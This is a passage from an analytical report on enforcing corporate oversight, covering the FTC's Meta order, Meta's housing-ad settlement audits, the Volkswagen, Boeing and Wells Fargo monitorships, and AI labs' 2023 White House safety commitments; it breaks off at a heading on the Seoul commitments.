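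Meta called the FTC's move to modify the order a "political stunt" and promised to fight it, JD Supra (2023) reported. It filed a 179-page response in April 2024. By January 2025 the commissioners had issued a decision on their authority to modify the order, according to the FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025). The dispute continued in late 2026, when Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only his court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

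Both sides can cite some legal text in their favor. Federal law lets the FTC reopen its own orders at any time, after notice and a chance for a hearing. But the 2020 order began as an attachment to a court settlement, and the court kept jurisdiction to interpret, modify and enforce that settlement. The Microsoft decree avoided this problem because its supervising judge clearly had the power to modify it. Involving both a court and an agency in Facebook's case was supposed to make the order stronger, but it also gave Meta grounds to dispute which of them could tighten it. That dispute was still going on more than three years after the FTC proposed the new terms.

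In a separate, faster-moving case, a New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy and its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The next month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the 2019 penalty (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). Since 2012, the FTC's orders had banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. But the 2020 order, like the first, limited the assessor to the privacy program, so the assessor was still not responsible for comparing Meta's public statements with its conduct.

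## Meta's housing-advertising settlement, 2022 to 2026

When Meta settled a housing discrimination case in 2022, it agreed to meet percentage targets, which are easier to measure than the "reasonable" program its privacy orders required. An outside reviewer checked the company's figures every four months. The settlement ran until June 27, 2026, but the last review on the government's public list covers a period that ended in August 2024.

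### How ads reached uneven audiences

In August 2018 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the company. HUD objected to the options Facebook gave advertisers for choosing who could see a housing ad, and to how Facebook's system then delivered the ad within that audience.

A 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, changed the targeting options available to advertisers. Meta now bars US advertisers from targeting housing ads by age, gender or ZIP code, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). In 2019 it also replaced Lookalike Audiences, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, with Special Ad Audiences (Search Engine Land, *HUD settlement changes the way Meta delivers housing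 ads*). These changes did not alter Meta's ad delivery system.

That system holds an auction whenever it has a chance to show a user an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord bids $2 for an apartment ad, and Meta's model predicts a 3 percent chance that a certain woman will click and a 2 percent chance that a certain man will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents in the auction to reach her and 4 cents in the auction to reach him. If those predictions are typical, the ad will reach more women than men, even though the landlord asked for both.

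In June 2022 the government sued Meta in what the Justice Department called its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Law Week Colorado reports that the government accused Meta of *disparate treatment*, meaning that it intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and built algorithms that relied on them. The suit also alleged *disparate impact*, meaning that the algorithms affected protected groups differently, whatever Meta intended. Meta (2023) later acknowledged a narrower point, that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even when advertisers could not target by gender, age or ZIP code.

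### A settlement with the numbers left blank

A federal court in New York approved the settlement six days after the government sued. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a new delivery system for them, which it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

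Nobody yet knew how well such a system would work, so the settlement left the targets for later. According to the Department of Justice, the two sides had until December 16, 2022, to agree on them, and Meta then had until the end of the month to start using the system. If they failed to agree, the settlement would become void and the government could take the original case to trial. This gave the government considerable leverage, because Meta had little reason to worry about a $115,054 penalty but might worry about a trial over its advertising algorithms. BrooklynSpeaks, by contrast, had to give up its claims when it settled.

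The two sides agreed on the targets on January 6, 2023, apparently after the court had given them more time. Their agreement extended the settlement to June 27, 2026, under the court's supervision. Meta would be released on that date without having to show that the problem was solved. The targets covered only sex and estimated race, although the complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin.

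VRS works by changing the bid. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, Meta compares their demographics with those of the audience the advertiser chose, and repeats the comparison as the ad runs. If men are seeing too little of the apartment ad, VRS can raise the bid in auctions where that is likely to help. Multiplying the $2 bid by 1.5 for the man in the example would make the ad worth 6 cents in his auction too. The part of the system that adjusts bids predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the imbalance, using a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience. It doesn't receive any individual's sex or race.

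### What variance measures

In this settlement, *variance* means the gap between the audience that could have seen an ad and the audience that did. (Statisticians use the word for something else.) The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. The *actual audience* is the part of that group that saw this ad. Meta measures both in *impressions*, or individual showings of an ad, so heavy users count for more. For each group, it compares the share of all recent ad impressions in the eligible audience with the share of this ad's impressions:

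Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose that women and men each account for 50 percent of the eligible audience's impressions, but the ad's own impressions split 58 to 42. The variance is

½ × (|0.50 − 0.58| + |0.50 − 0.42|) = 0.08, or 8%

That means 8 of every 100 impressions would have to move from one sex to the other to match the eligible audience. The general name for this measure is *earth mover's distance*, because it resembles the amount of soil someone would have to shovel to turn one set of piles into another.

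For race, Meta uses four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other. If their eligible shares are 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent and their actual shares are 65, 18, 9 and 8 percent, the variance is ½ × (10 + 2 + 6 + 2) = 10%. That ad would just satisfy a 10 percent limit, although African American users received 9 percent of its impressions instead of 15, a shortfall of two-fifths. Because the measure adds up every group's gap, it can be low even when a small group loses much of its share.

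The settlement set targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance stayed within a limit. Under the final targets, 91.7 percent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within 10 percent for sex, and 81.0 percent for race. For the 5 percent limit, the targets were 84.5 percent for sex and 61.0 percent for race. Slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads outside the required share could exceed the limit by any amount, so under the 10 percent limit, an ad with a variance of 40 percent counted the same as one with 11 percent.

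### Five reports and no missed targets

The outside reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid it, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), covered the system's first four months, and four more followed under the same title. They give these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the target first and Meta's result second:

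| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 82.6 / 89.7 | 73.2 / 81.6 | 72.2 / 77.2 | 54.3 / 56.7 |
| May–Aug 2023 | 87.2 / 94.5 | 79.1 / 89.1 | 76.1 / 81.0 | 57.5 / 61.6 |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | 91.7 / 94.8 | 84.5 / 86.9 | 81.0 / 82.3 | 61.0 / 63.4 |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | 91.7 / 95.5 | 84.5 / 87.5 | 81.0 / 82.9 | 61.0 / 64.3 |
| May–Aug 2024 | 91.7 / 95.1 | 84.5 / 89.0 | 81.0 / 85.5 | 61.0 / 68.8 |

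In every period, Meta also met the four targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. It came closest to missing one in late 2023, when the final targets took effect. In that period, 81.3 percent of these ads were within 10 percent for race, against a target of 80.1 percent.

Guidehouse checked both whether these figures were high enough and how Meta produced them. Its first report, in June 2023, concentrated on race. Meta has no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code using census statistics. Meta counts a person in a group if the estimated chance that they belong to it is above 50 percent. It then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called *differential privacy*, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

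Guidehouse did not have user-level data from the real ads, so it tested this process on synthetic data (invented users and ads). Meta ran the data through its process 30 times, and Guidehouse calculated the same figures without noise. The noise made Meta look worse by reducing the share of ads within 5 percent from 54.2 percent to an average of 32.9 percent. It also made the figures for single ads unreliable. For one invented ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent, although the ad had not changed.

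The second report, from October 2023, covered sampling. For each ad, Meta measures a sample of a few thousand users instead of the whole eligible audience. Guidehouse found that the samples had the right mix of people by sex and race. But when it used the full invented audience, 39.2 percent of the ads were within 5 percent for race, compared with 43.6 percent in Meta's samples and 41.4 percent in Guidehouse's own. The 4.4-point gap between Meta's samples and the full audience was slightly larger than Meta's 4.1-point margin over the corresponding target for larger ads. This suggests that sampling could make Meta's results look a few points better than they are. It is not evidence that Meta missed the target, because Guidehouse considered the samples large enough and invented ads may not behave like real ones.

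Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that these tests had also led Meta to examine its sampling more closely, and that Meta had found some samples were smaller than it requested. In the five weeks for which Meta had data, about 10 percent of samples contained less than three-quarters of the requested users, although Meta had designed the system to raise an alert when more than 1 percent fell that short. Guidehouse estimated the effect on the whole four months and concluded that Meta would still have met its targets. Meta introduced a replacement system on January 16, 2024.

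In June 2024 Guidehouse found that Meta's calculation had omitted housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as employment or credit ads. VRS had processed those ads, and Meta still met every target when Guidehouse included them.

In the fifth report, of October 2024, Guidehouse identified two situations in which noise could improve Meta's results, although Meta had argued that it would not do so on average. The first was a cluster of ads just above a limit, since noise might push some of them below it. Guidehouse found more ads just below the limits than just above. The second was a large number of ads with few impressions, because Meta replaced any negative count with zero after adding noise. Guidehouse considered this replacement reasonable and consistent with the settlement's definitions.

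### What Guidehouse had to take from Meta

Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in all five reports. This was almost inevitable because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had already compiled for each ad. If Meta had miscounted impressions, both sets of figures would have been wrong. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had little way to confirm the totals. The synthetic data was more useful because it tested Meta's process and led to the discovery of the sampling fault.

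Guidehouse still had a firmer standard than PwC, which had judged Facebook's privacy controls by the company's own description of them. The Justice Department had negotiated Meta's housing targets, and Guidehouse could not change them to suit its client. But some of the choices about how to measure the results came from Meta. In its first report, Guidehouse wrote that Meta had "represented" to it that the noise and the 50 percent threshold were settled when the company worked out the metrics with the department. In its second, Guidehouse cited the written agreement for the noise and the sampling, but only a 2021 paper by Meta for the threshold. The results were sensitive to that threshold, though Guidehouse found it consistent with academic and regulatory practice.

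Under the settlement, Guidehouse could have asked for more information. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court could settle disputes about what that included. But because of storage limits, Meta kept the full eligible audience for an ad only briefly before sampling it, and Guidehouse could not obtain data that no longer existed.

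### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran pairs of identical ads for a day on a budget of $20 each, and labeled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. None of the ads was about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and one ad in each pair had to go unlabeled. Some advertised things likely to attract an uneven audience, such as golf or a hair product associated with Black women. The researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race, and used the location of the people who saw each ad to infer their race.

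In all 18 pairs that tested race, VRS brought variance from above 10 percent to below 10 percent, and in 15 of them to below 5 percent. The low variance is partly a product of the method, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the results of the VRS ads themselves. But ads for very different products ended up with a similar racial mix once VRS was on, which would be hard to explain if the system did nothing.

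They then labeled the hair-product ad as a job ad or a credit ad instead. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to both categories in 2023, but the settlement's targets did not apply to them. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the ad's audience without VRS, and 43 to 44 percent when it ran as a housing ad, which was close to the estimated eligible share. When it ran as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, and variance stayed above 10 percent. The sample was small, with one ad and three repetitions, but Meta appears to have run a noticeably weaker version of VRS where it had no enforceable target.

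VRS also had drawbacks that the settlement did not measure. On average, the housing version of an ad reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost the advertiser 12 percent more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, VRS narrowed the gap between the two groups being compared but showed the ad less to both. When the researchers instead split the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate ad for each group, they reached more people in nearly all cases. This suggests that the drawbacks came from Meta's design and not from the goal of a balanced audience.

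Imana and colleagues also found two gaps in the targets. Variance counts impressions, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced if the eligible audience is 50/50. Coverage counts ads regardless of their size, so Meta could meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest ones unchanged. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms. The largest 19 percent of ads, the share allowed to exceed the 10 percent limit for race, accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. They found no evidence that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse could have checked, because the data Meta already sent it included each ad's impressions.

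### After the last published report

In December 2023, Austin promised on Meta's website that future reports would appear there "on an ongoing basis". Guidehouse issued at least three more reports, but Meta had not updated the page when the settlement expired two and a half years later. The Justice Department posted those three, but its case page listed nothing newer in December 2025, when at least three further reviews should have been finished. The department had last updated that page on January 21, 2025, the day after a new administration took office. Federal prosecutors in New York last updated their separate page for the case, the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), on January 24.

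The change of administration is an obvious explanation for the silence, but the dates alone don't prove it. Guidehouse may have kept reporting to the department in private, but the public has no verified figures for the last 22 months of the four-year settlement. Meta was comfortably above its targets in the last published period, and its margin on race was growing, so there is no particular sign that it was about to fall short. If it did, only Meta, Guidehouse and the department could have known, and only the department had a reason to object.

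*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) reports that Meta was still applying VRS to housing, employment and credit ads in July 2025. Meta's practice since the settlement expired is less clear. Three weeks after the expiry, Meta's page still described VRS as a current system and did not mention that the settlement had ended. The government or a private group could still sue over biased delivery under the Fair Housing Act, but they would have to prove discrimination rather than show that Meta had missed a required percentage. Meta's use of VRS for housing ads is now voluntary and has no outside targets, as was already the case for job and credit ads.

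Outsiders can at least check whether VRS is still working. The paired test needs only an advertiser's account and a suitable list of voters, and the ads in the main experiment had a total budget of $1,440 (36 × 2 × $20).

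## Settlement monitors and release conditions: Volkswagen, Boeing and Wells Fargo

Meta's housing-advertising settlement expired on a fixed date without requiring the company to show that it had solved the problem. US authorities set different terms for releasing three other companies from supervision. Volkswagen needed a certificate from an outside monitor. Boeing had to complete a three-year term without prosecutors finding a breach, and Wells Fargo could not grow until its regulator was satisfied.

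### How a monitorship works

A corporate monitor usually examines a company's *compliance program*, the training, record-keeping and other controls meant to stop employees from breaking the law. The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) sets out the steps of this examination. Prosecutors negotiated the agreement with Boeing, and although a judge rejected it, its terms show what a monitor can and cannot do.

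For Boeing's monitor, prosecutors would have advertised for candidates and picked six. Boeing could have struck one name, and prosecutors would have chosen from the rest. Volkswagen had a larger role, because its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice let it propose three candidates, though prosecutors could ask for more. The company pays the monitor in such arrangements. To limit the influence this gives it, Boeing would have had to promise not to hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for three years after the monitorship, or to discuss doing so during it.

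The work itself would have gone as follows:

1. Within 60 days of starting, the monitor writes a work plan. The company and prosecutors comment on it, and prosecutors settle any disagreement.
2. The monitor begins the first review within 120 days of starting and reports within another 150.
3. The company has 150 days to adopt every recommendation. If it considers one too expensive or impractical, it must propose another way to achieve the same goal. It need not carry out a disputed recommendation while prosecutors decide.
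4. The monitor repeats the process at least twice.
5. After the third review, the monitor certifies whether the program is "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect fraud. This must happen at least 60 days before the term ends, and prosecutors can extend the term.

Boeing would have had to give the monitor access to documents, buildings and staff related to the compliance program, which is far more access than Guidehouse had to Meta's data. But Boeing could still have withheld confidential communications with its lawyers, and the monitor could have relied on Boeing's own audits if it considered them good enough.

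The monitor also had no authority to review engineering or manufacturing decisions; that remained the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A monitor could have examined whether Boeing had a reliable way to catch false factory records, but not whether it was building a particular aircraft well.

### Volkswagen, 2017 to 2020

US authorities revealed in September 2015 that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, using software that reduced pollution during a test and allowed more of it on the road. The cheating affected 11 million cars worldwide. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, and that June Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, became its monitor for three years.

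Thompson had two roles with different rules on publicity. As monitor under the criminal plea, he wrote three reports that the agreement kept secret, according to *Independent monitor*, part of Volkswagen's 2019 annual report. As auditor under civil settlements with federal and California authorities, he published a report every year.

In the first public report, in August 2018, Thompson objected to how Volkswagen was using privacy rules and legal privilege to withhold information, as DW's *VW auditor* (2018) reports. The plea agreement exempted validly privileged material and material covered by data protection law from the company's duty to cooperate with prosecutors, so Volkswagen had some basis for refusing, and the dispute was over how much it could withhold.

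Later that year, Thompson said his team had read thousands of pages of company records and interviewed hundreds of people at Volkswagen, from ordinary staff to executives. The next step was to test whether the new procedures worked. "Ultimately I must certify that the company's compliance program is effective," he said, according to *Still a lot of work to do for VW after diesel scandal*.

In October 2019, about eight months before the monitorship was due to end, Volkswagen announced that the Justice Department and Thompson had extended it by 90 days. The company needed the time to finish testing its new measures, including those Thompson had recommended, and to adjust them where necessary. In September 2020, Thompson announced that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement. Collision Repair, which reposted his announcement, notes that the monitorship never covered Porsche,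 one of Volkswagen's brands.

The 90-day extension was short relative to the three-year term, but Volkswagen could not simply wait for the term to end, because Thompson had to be willing to certify its compliance program. His certificate covered the program's design and operation, so it did not guarantee that nobody at Volkswagen was cheating. According to Volkswagen, his last audit found no new violations of the relevant settlements, which is some evidence about conduct.

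Some outside checking continued after he left, because Volkswagen had accepted a second auditor for three years in a 2019 settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency. Without the settlement, the company could have been excluded from US public contracts.

### The case for and against confidential reports

The proposed Boeing agreement gives the usual reasons for keeping monitors' reports confidential. The reports are likely to contain business secrets, and publishing them could discourage cooperation or interfere with investigations. These concerns are reasonable. An engineer may be less willing to describe a colleague's shortcuts if the description could appear in a newspaper.

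If only prosecutors and the company can read a monitor's report, nobody else can tell whether prosecutors acted on it. In the deterrence condition, a monitor can raise the chance of detection (p) without raising the chance of enforcement (q). Volkswagen's case suggests that a monitor can make some findings public and still do the job. Thompson's public audits did not stop him from finishing his confidential work, and without the first of them, outsiders might never have learned that the company was withholding information from him.

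Under Boeing's agreement, the monitor would have filed a public summary with the court within 30 days of each report, a compromise that Volkswagen's monitorship apparently lacked. Boeing and prosecutors could have commented on the draft, but only to correct errors or protect confidential and personal information. The summaries would at least have shown whether the monitor was still finding problems.

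### Boeing's first agreement, without a monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots flying them were unfamiliar with changes to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight controls. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft.

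On January 7, 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution for three years. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Boeing to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty of $243.6 million equaled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so on its own it would have deterred the fraud only if Boeing had been certain of being caught.

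Prosecutors decided Boeing did not need a monitor. They reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. They noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the expanded role of MCAS. They also credited Boeing for improvements it had already made. The company would instead review its own compliance program and report to prosecutors at least every three months.

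The agreement's default favored Boeing. If prosecutors found no breach during the term or in the six months after it, they had to ask the court to dismiss the charge permanently. Boeing's chief executive and finance chief had to certify when the term ended that the company had disclosed any evidence of fraud, but no outsider had to certify that the compliance program worked.

### The door panel and the finding of breach

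On January 5, 2024, two days before the term of Boeing's agreement ended, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The accident renewed scrutiny of Boeing's factories just as prosecutors entered the last six months in which they could find a breach. They declared one on May 14, with less than two months left.

It is tempting to say that the accident caused this decision, and the timing makes some connection likely. But prosecutors' published grounds do not mention it. They concern weaknesses in how Boeing built aircraft and kept records throughout the three years:

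- **Work out of sequence.** Boeing's own safety assessments from 2021 to 2023 warned that doing assembly steps in the wrong order could lead to the delivery of unsafe aircraft. Senior executives gave priority to keeping aircraft moving through the factories.
- **Missing removal records.** Employees had to document any installed part they took out, so that others could check its reinstallation. Boeing received numerous reports that employees were not doing so.
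- **False stamps.** Mechanics and inspectors stamp a record to confirm that they have finished a task properly. Boeing received hundreds of reports of improper stamping, and in April 2024 it told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

Boeing relied on these factory records when it certified to the FAA that each aircraft was fit to fly, which linked them to fraud. Prosecutors could treat poor records as a breach because Boeing had promised a program to prevent fraud "throughout its operations", not just among the technical pilots. In this case, a broad duty was easier to enforce than a narrow one would have been. Boeing's disclosures and improvements count in its favor, and it did not adopt the prosecutors' account of the breach.

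Most of the warning signs had been in Boeing's files for some time. A monitor with access to those files might have found them before 2024, though one focused on how Boeing communicated with regulators could have missed problems on the factory floor. The case does show that a set date can arrive before anyone outside the company has decided whether the work is finished, since Boeing came within two months of a permanent dismissal.

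### From a guilty plea to a consultant

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, accept a monitor for three years and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. OPB (2025) reports that he objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He later gave another reason, that Boeing would have had a veto over the choice, apparently meaning its right to strike one of the six candidates.

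By May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors had dropped both the guilty plea and the monitor rather than renegotiate how to select one. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) kept the penalty and the spending requirement and added $444.5 million for the families, or about $1.3 million for each victim's estate. Boeing would choose and employ an "Independent Compliance Consultant," who would assess its progress and report to prosecutors for two years.

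The department defended the change by citing Boeing's improvements since the breach and the FAA's closer oversight since January 2024. It also argued that the outcome of a trial would be uncertain, while an agreement would bring immediate benefits. A jury had already acquitted one of the technical pilots.

Some families supported the agreement, but others asked O'Connor not to dismiss the charge. They objected that the agreement had no independent monitor, that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, and that prosecutors could not revive the charge after a breach because too much time had passed. They also accused prosecutors of bypassing the judge by signing the agreement before he ruled.

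O'Connor agreed with much of this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. He also found it hard to see why a company that had broken one agreement under intense scrutiny could now choose its own consultant. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, because binding precedent let him refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, failed to give adequate reasons or neglected their duties to the victims.

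The families had little more success on appeal. They had first challenged the 2021 agreement because prosecutors negotiated it without consulting them, which a court found had violated their rights as crime victims. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that it was too early to intervene. In 2026 it held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that Boeing's breach had ended the agreement and left nothing to challenge. The families' lawyer called this a bait and switch in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The complaint is understandable, because at no point would a court decide whether to set the first agreement aside.

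The appeals court found that prosecutors had consulted the families sufficiently on the 2025 agreement, and it said it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It rejected the families' fear that the charge had expired. The charge was still pending when Boeing signed, so prosecutors could file it again after a breach. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect in June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

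Boeing's obligations run until at least the end of May 2027. Prosecutors can extend them by up to a year or end them early, and they alone decide whether Boeing has complied. The families can report problems but cannot force anyone to act. The settlement also gave them a reason to want the case over, because the administrator could not pay the new compensation until the court dismissed the charge.

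### The 2025 policy on monitors

Boeing's switch from a monitor to a consultant was consistent with a wider change at the Justice Department. Galeotti issued his memo on May 12, 2025, eleven days before prosecutors told the court of their new deal with Boeing. According to Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?*, prosecutors should now impose a monitor only when they cannot expect a company to build an effective program or prevent further misconduct without one. They must also keep the monitor's task narrow and limit its cost and disruption.

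Companies in heavily regulated industries, and those that hire their own compliance consultants, are now less likely to get a monitor, according to Mondaq's *The Exception, Not the Rule*. Boeing fits both descriptions. The department will also keep monitors' budgets under review, according to the memo.

Some of this is defensible, because a monitor who bills for time has a reason to find more work and the company has little power to refuse. Page and Childers made a similar complaint about the committee that tested Microsoft's manuals. But reviewing a monitor's budget addresses that problem without removing the monitor.

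The department's decision to review existing monitorships is harder to reconcile with releasing companies only once they prove compliance. If a policy change can end a monitorship before the monitor certifies anything, a company has less reason to earn certification quickly. Policy has changed before. A 2018 memo limited monitors to cases of "demonstrable need", but from 2021 the department no longer treated them as the exception, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). A three-year monitorship that begins late in one presidency will probably end under another.

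These cases are weak evidence on whether monitors improve conduct. Volkswagen had a monitor and its auditor found no new violations, while Boeing had none and broke its agreement, but the companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much about monitors. Comparing the later offenses of monitored and unmonitored companies would also be misleading, because prosecutors tend to impose monitors on companies they distrust. Monitored companies might therefore offend more often even if monitors help. The policy changes could allow a fairer test, since companies with similar records may have had monitors imposed in some years but not in others.

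### Wells Fargo and the limit on growth

Employees at Wells Fargo opened roughly 3.5 million accounts that customers did not want or need. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, barred the company from growing. This *asset cap* was the first of its kind, according to Virginia Business. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year.

The order set no expiration date for the cap. The bank first had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, then have an outside firm review the work. The Fed also did its own review. It lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, because the bank had met all the conditions for removal (Federal Reserve, 2025).

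Boeing's 2021 agreement would have released the company if prosecutors did nothing, whereas the Wells Fargo cap stayed in place unless the Fed acted to lift it. The bank was already bearing the loss L in the deterrence condition, so the Fed did not have to find a new breach or bring a case. If the regulator had been busy or distracted, the penalty would have lasted longer.

The cap also became more expensive as time passed. Take a hypothetical bank that earns 1 percent a year on its assets. Every $100 billion of growth it has to forgo costs it about $1 billion in annual profit. If fixing its controls would cost $5 billion and it can borrow at 5 percent, postponing the work for a year saves $250 million in interest:

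0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million, against a loss of 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Delay therefore costs the bank a net $750 million a year, and more as missed growth accumulates. A single fine has no such effect, because further delay costs the company nothing extra once it has paid.

The real cost to Wells Fargo is harder to estimate because it was mostly business the bank never did, and its size depends on how fast the bank would otherwise have grown. The cap held down the bank's valuation for as long as it was in place, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo's Asset Cap Lifted by Fed* (2025). Once it was lifted, the bank could seek more deposits and expand its investment banking. Shareholders, analysts and directors could see that the restriction was still there even when the scandal was no longer news. Charles Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, made it his goal to convince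 the Fed that the bank had changed. When the Fed agreed and lifted the cap, Wells Fargo (2025) announced the decision and a special award for its employees in the same press release.

In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), the Fed governor credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue. The cap probably helped get the attention of management and the board, but it did not work alone or quickly. Authorities kept penalizing the bank while the cap was in force. A letter to the Fed from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists a $385 million insurance settlement in 2019 and a $35 million fine for failing investment clients, though some of the conduct may have predated the cap.

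A cap can also harm customers, because a bank that cannot grow may turn them away. It also requires a regulator with continuing power over the business. The prosecutors in Boeing's case could threaten a trial, but they did not control how many aircraft the company could build.

The Fed kept the other requirements of the 2018 order in place after lifting the cap, so the bank could start growing again before it had met them all. Those requirements ended in March 2026, after the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that its improvements had made the risk program effective, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

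## Frontier labs' safety pledges and the laws that now bind some of them

The Federal Reserve could enforce its order against Wells Fargo because it already supervised the bank. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, made their first safety promises to governments that had no such power over them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share what they learned about risks, and protect their *model weights*, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found security flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research AI's risks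 to society and to apply AI to society's biggest problems.

The White House set no general deadline and named nobody to check compliance. The promises would last until regulation covered the same issues. At first they applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so they might never have applied to a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024 as the sixteenth signatory.

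*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their text. A company got a point if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

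The companies scored 52 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. They scored lowest on securing model weights. Across the three indicators for that commitment, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 percent, and 11 of them earned none.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have a legitimate reason not to describe their defenses to thieves, and they had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

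High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them, and they could not tell which steps a company would have taken without the commitments. Like the Brennan Center's review of the Munich accord, the study measures how well companies documented their efforts, and it gives the public little basis for saying that any company broke a promise.

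The Biden White House had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". It left office in January 2025, and the new president revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. The commitments were the companies' own, so he had no need to revoke them. A few weeks later, Anthropic removed a reference to the commitments from its website. After a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed, the company said it still stood by them. The episode was fairly small, but it shows that an outside group was still checking on the commitments after Biden left office. The Trump administration signed its own voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026.

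### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

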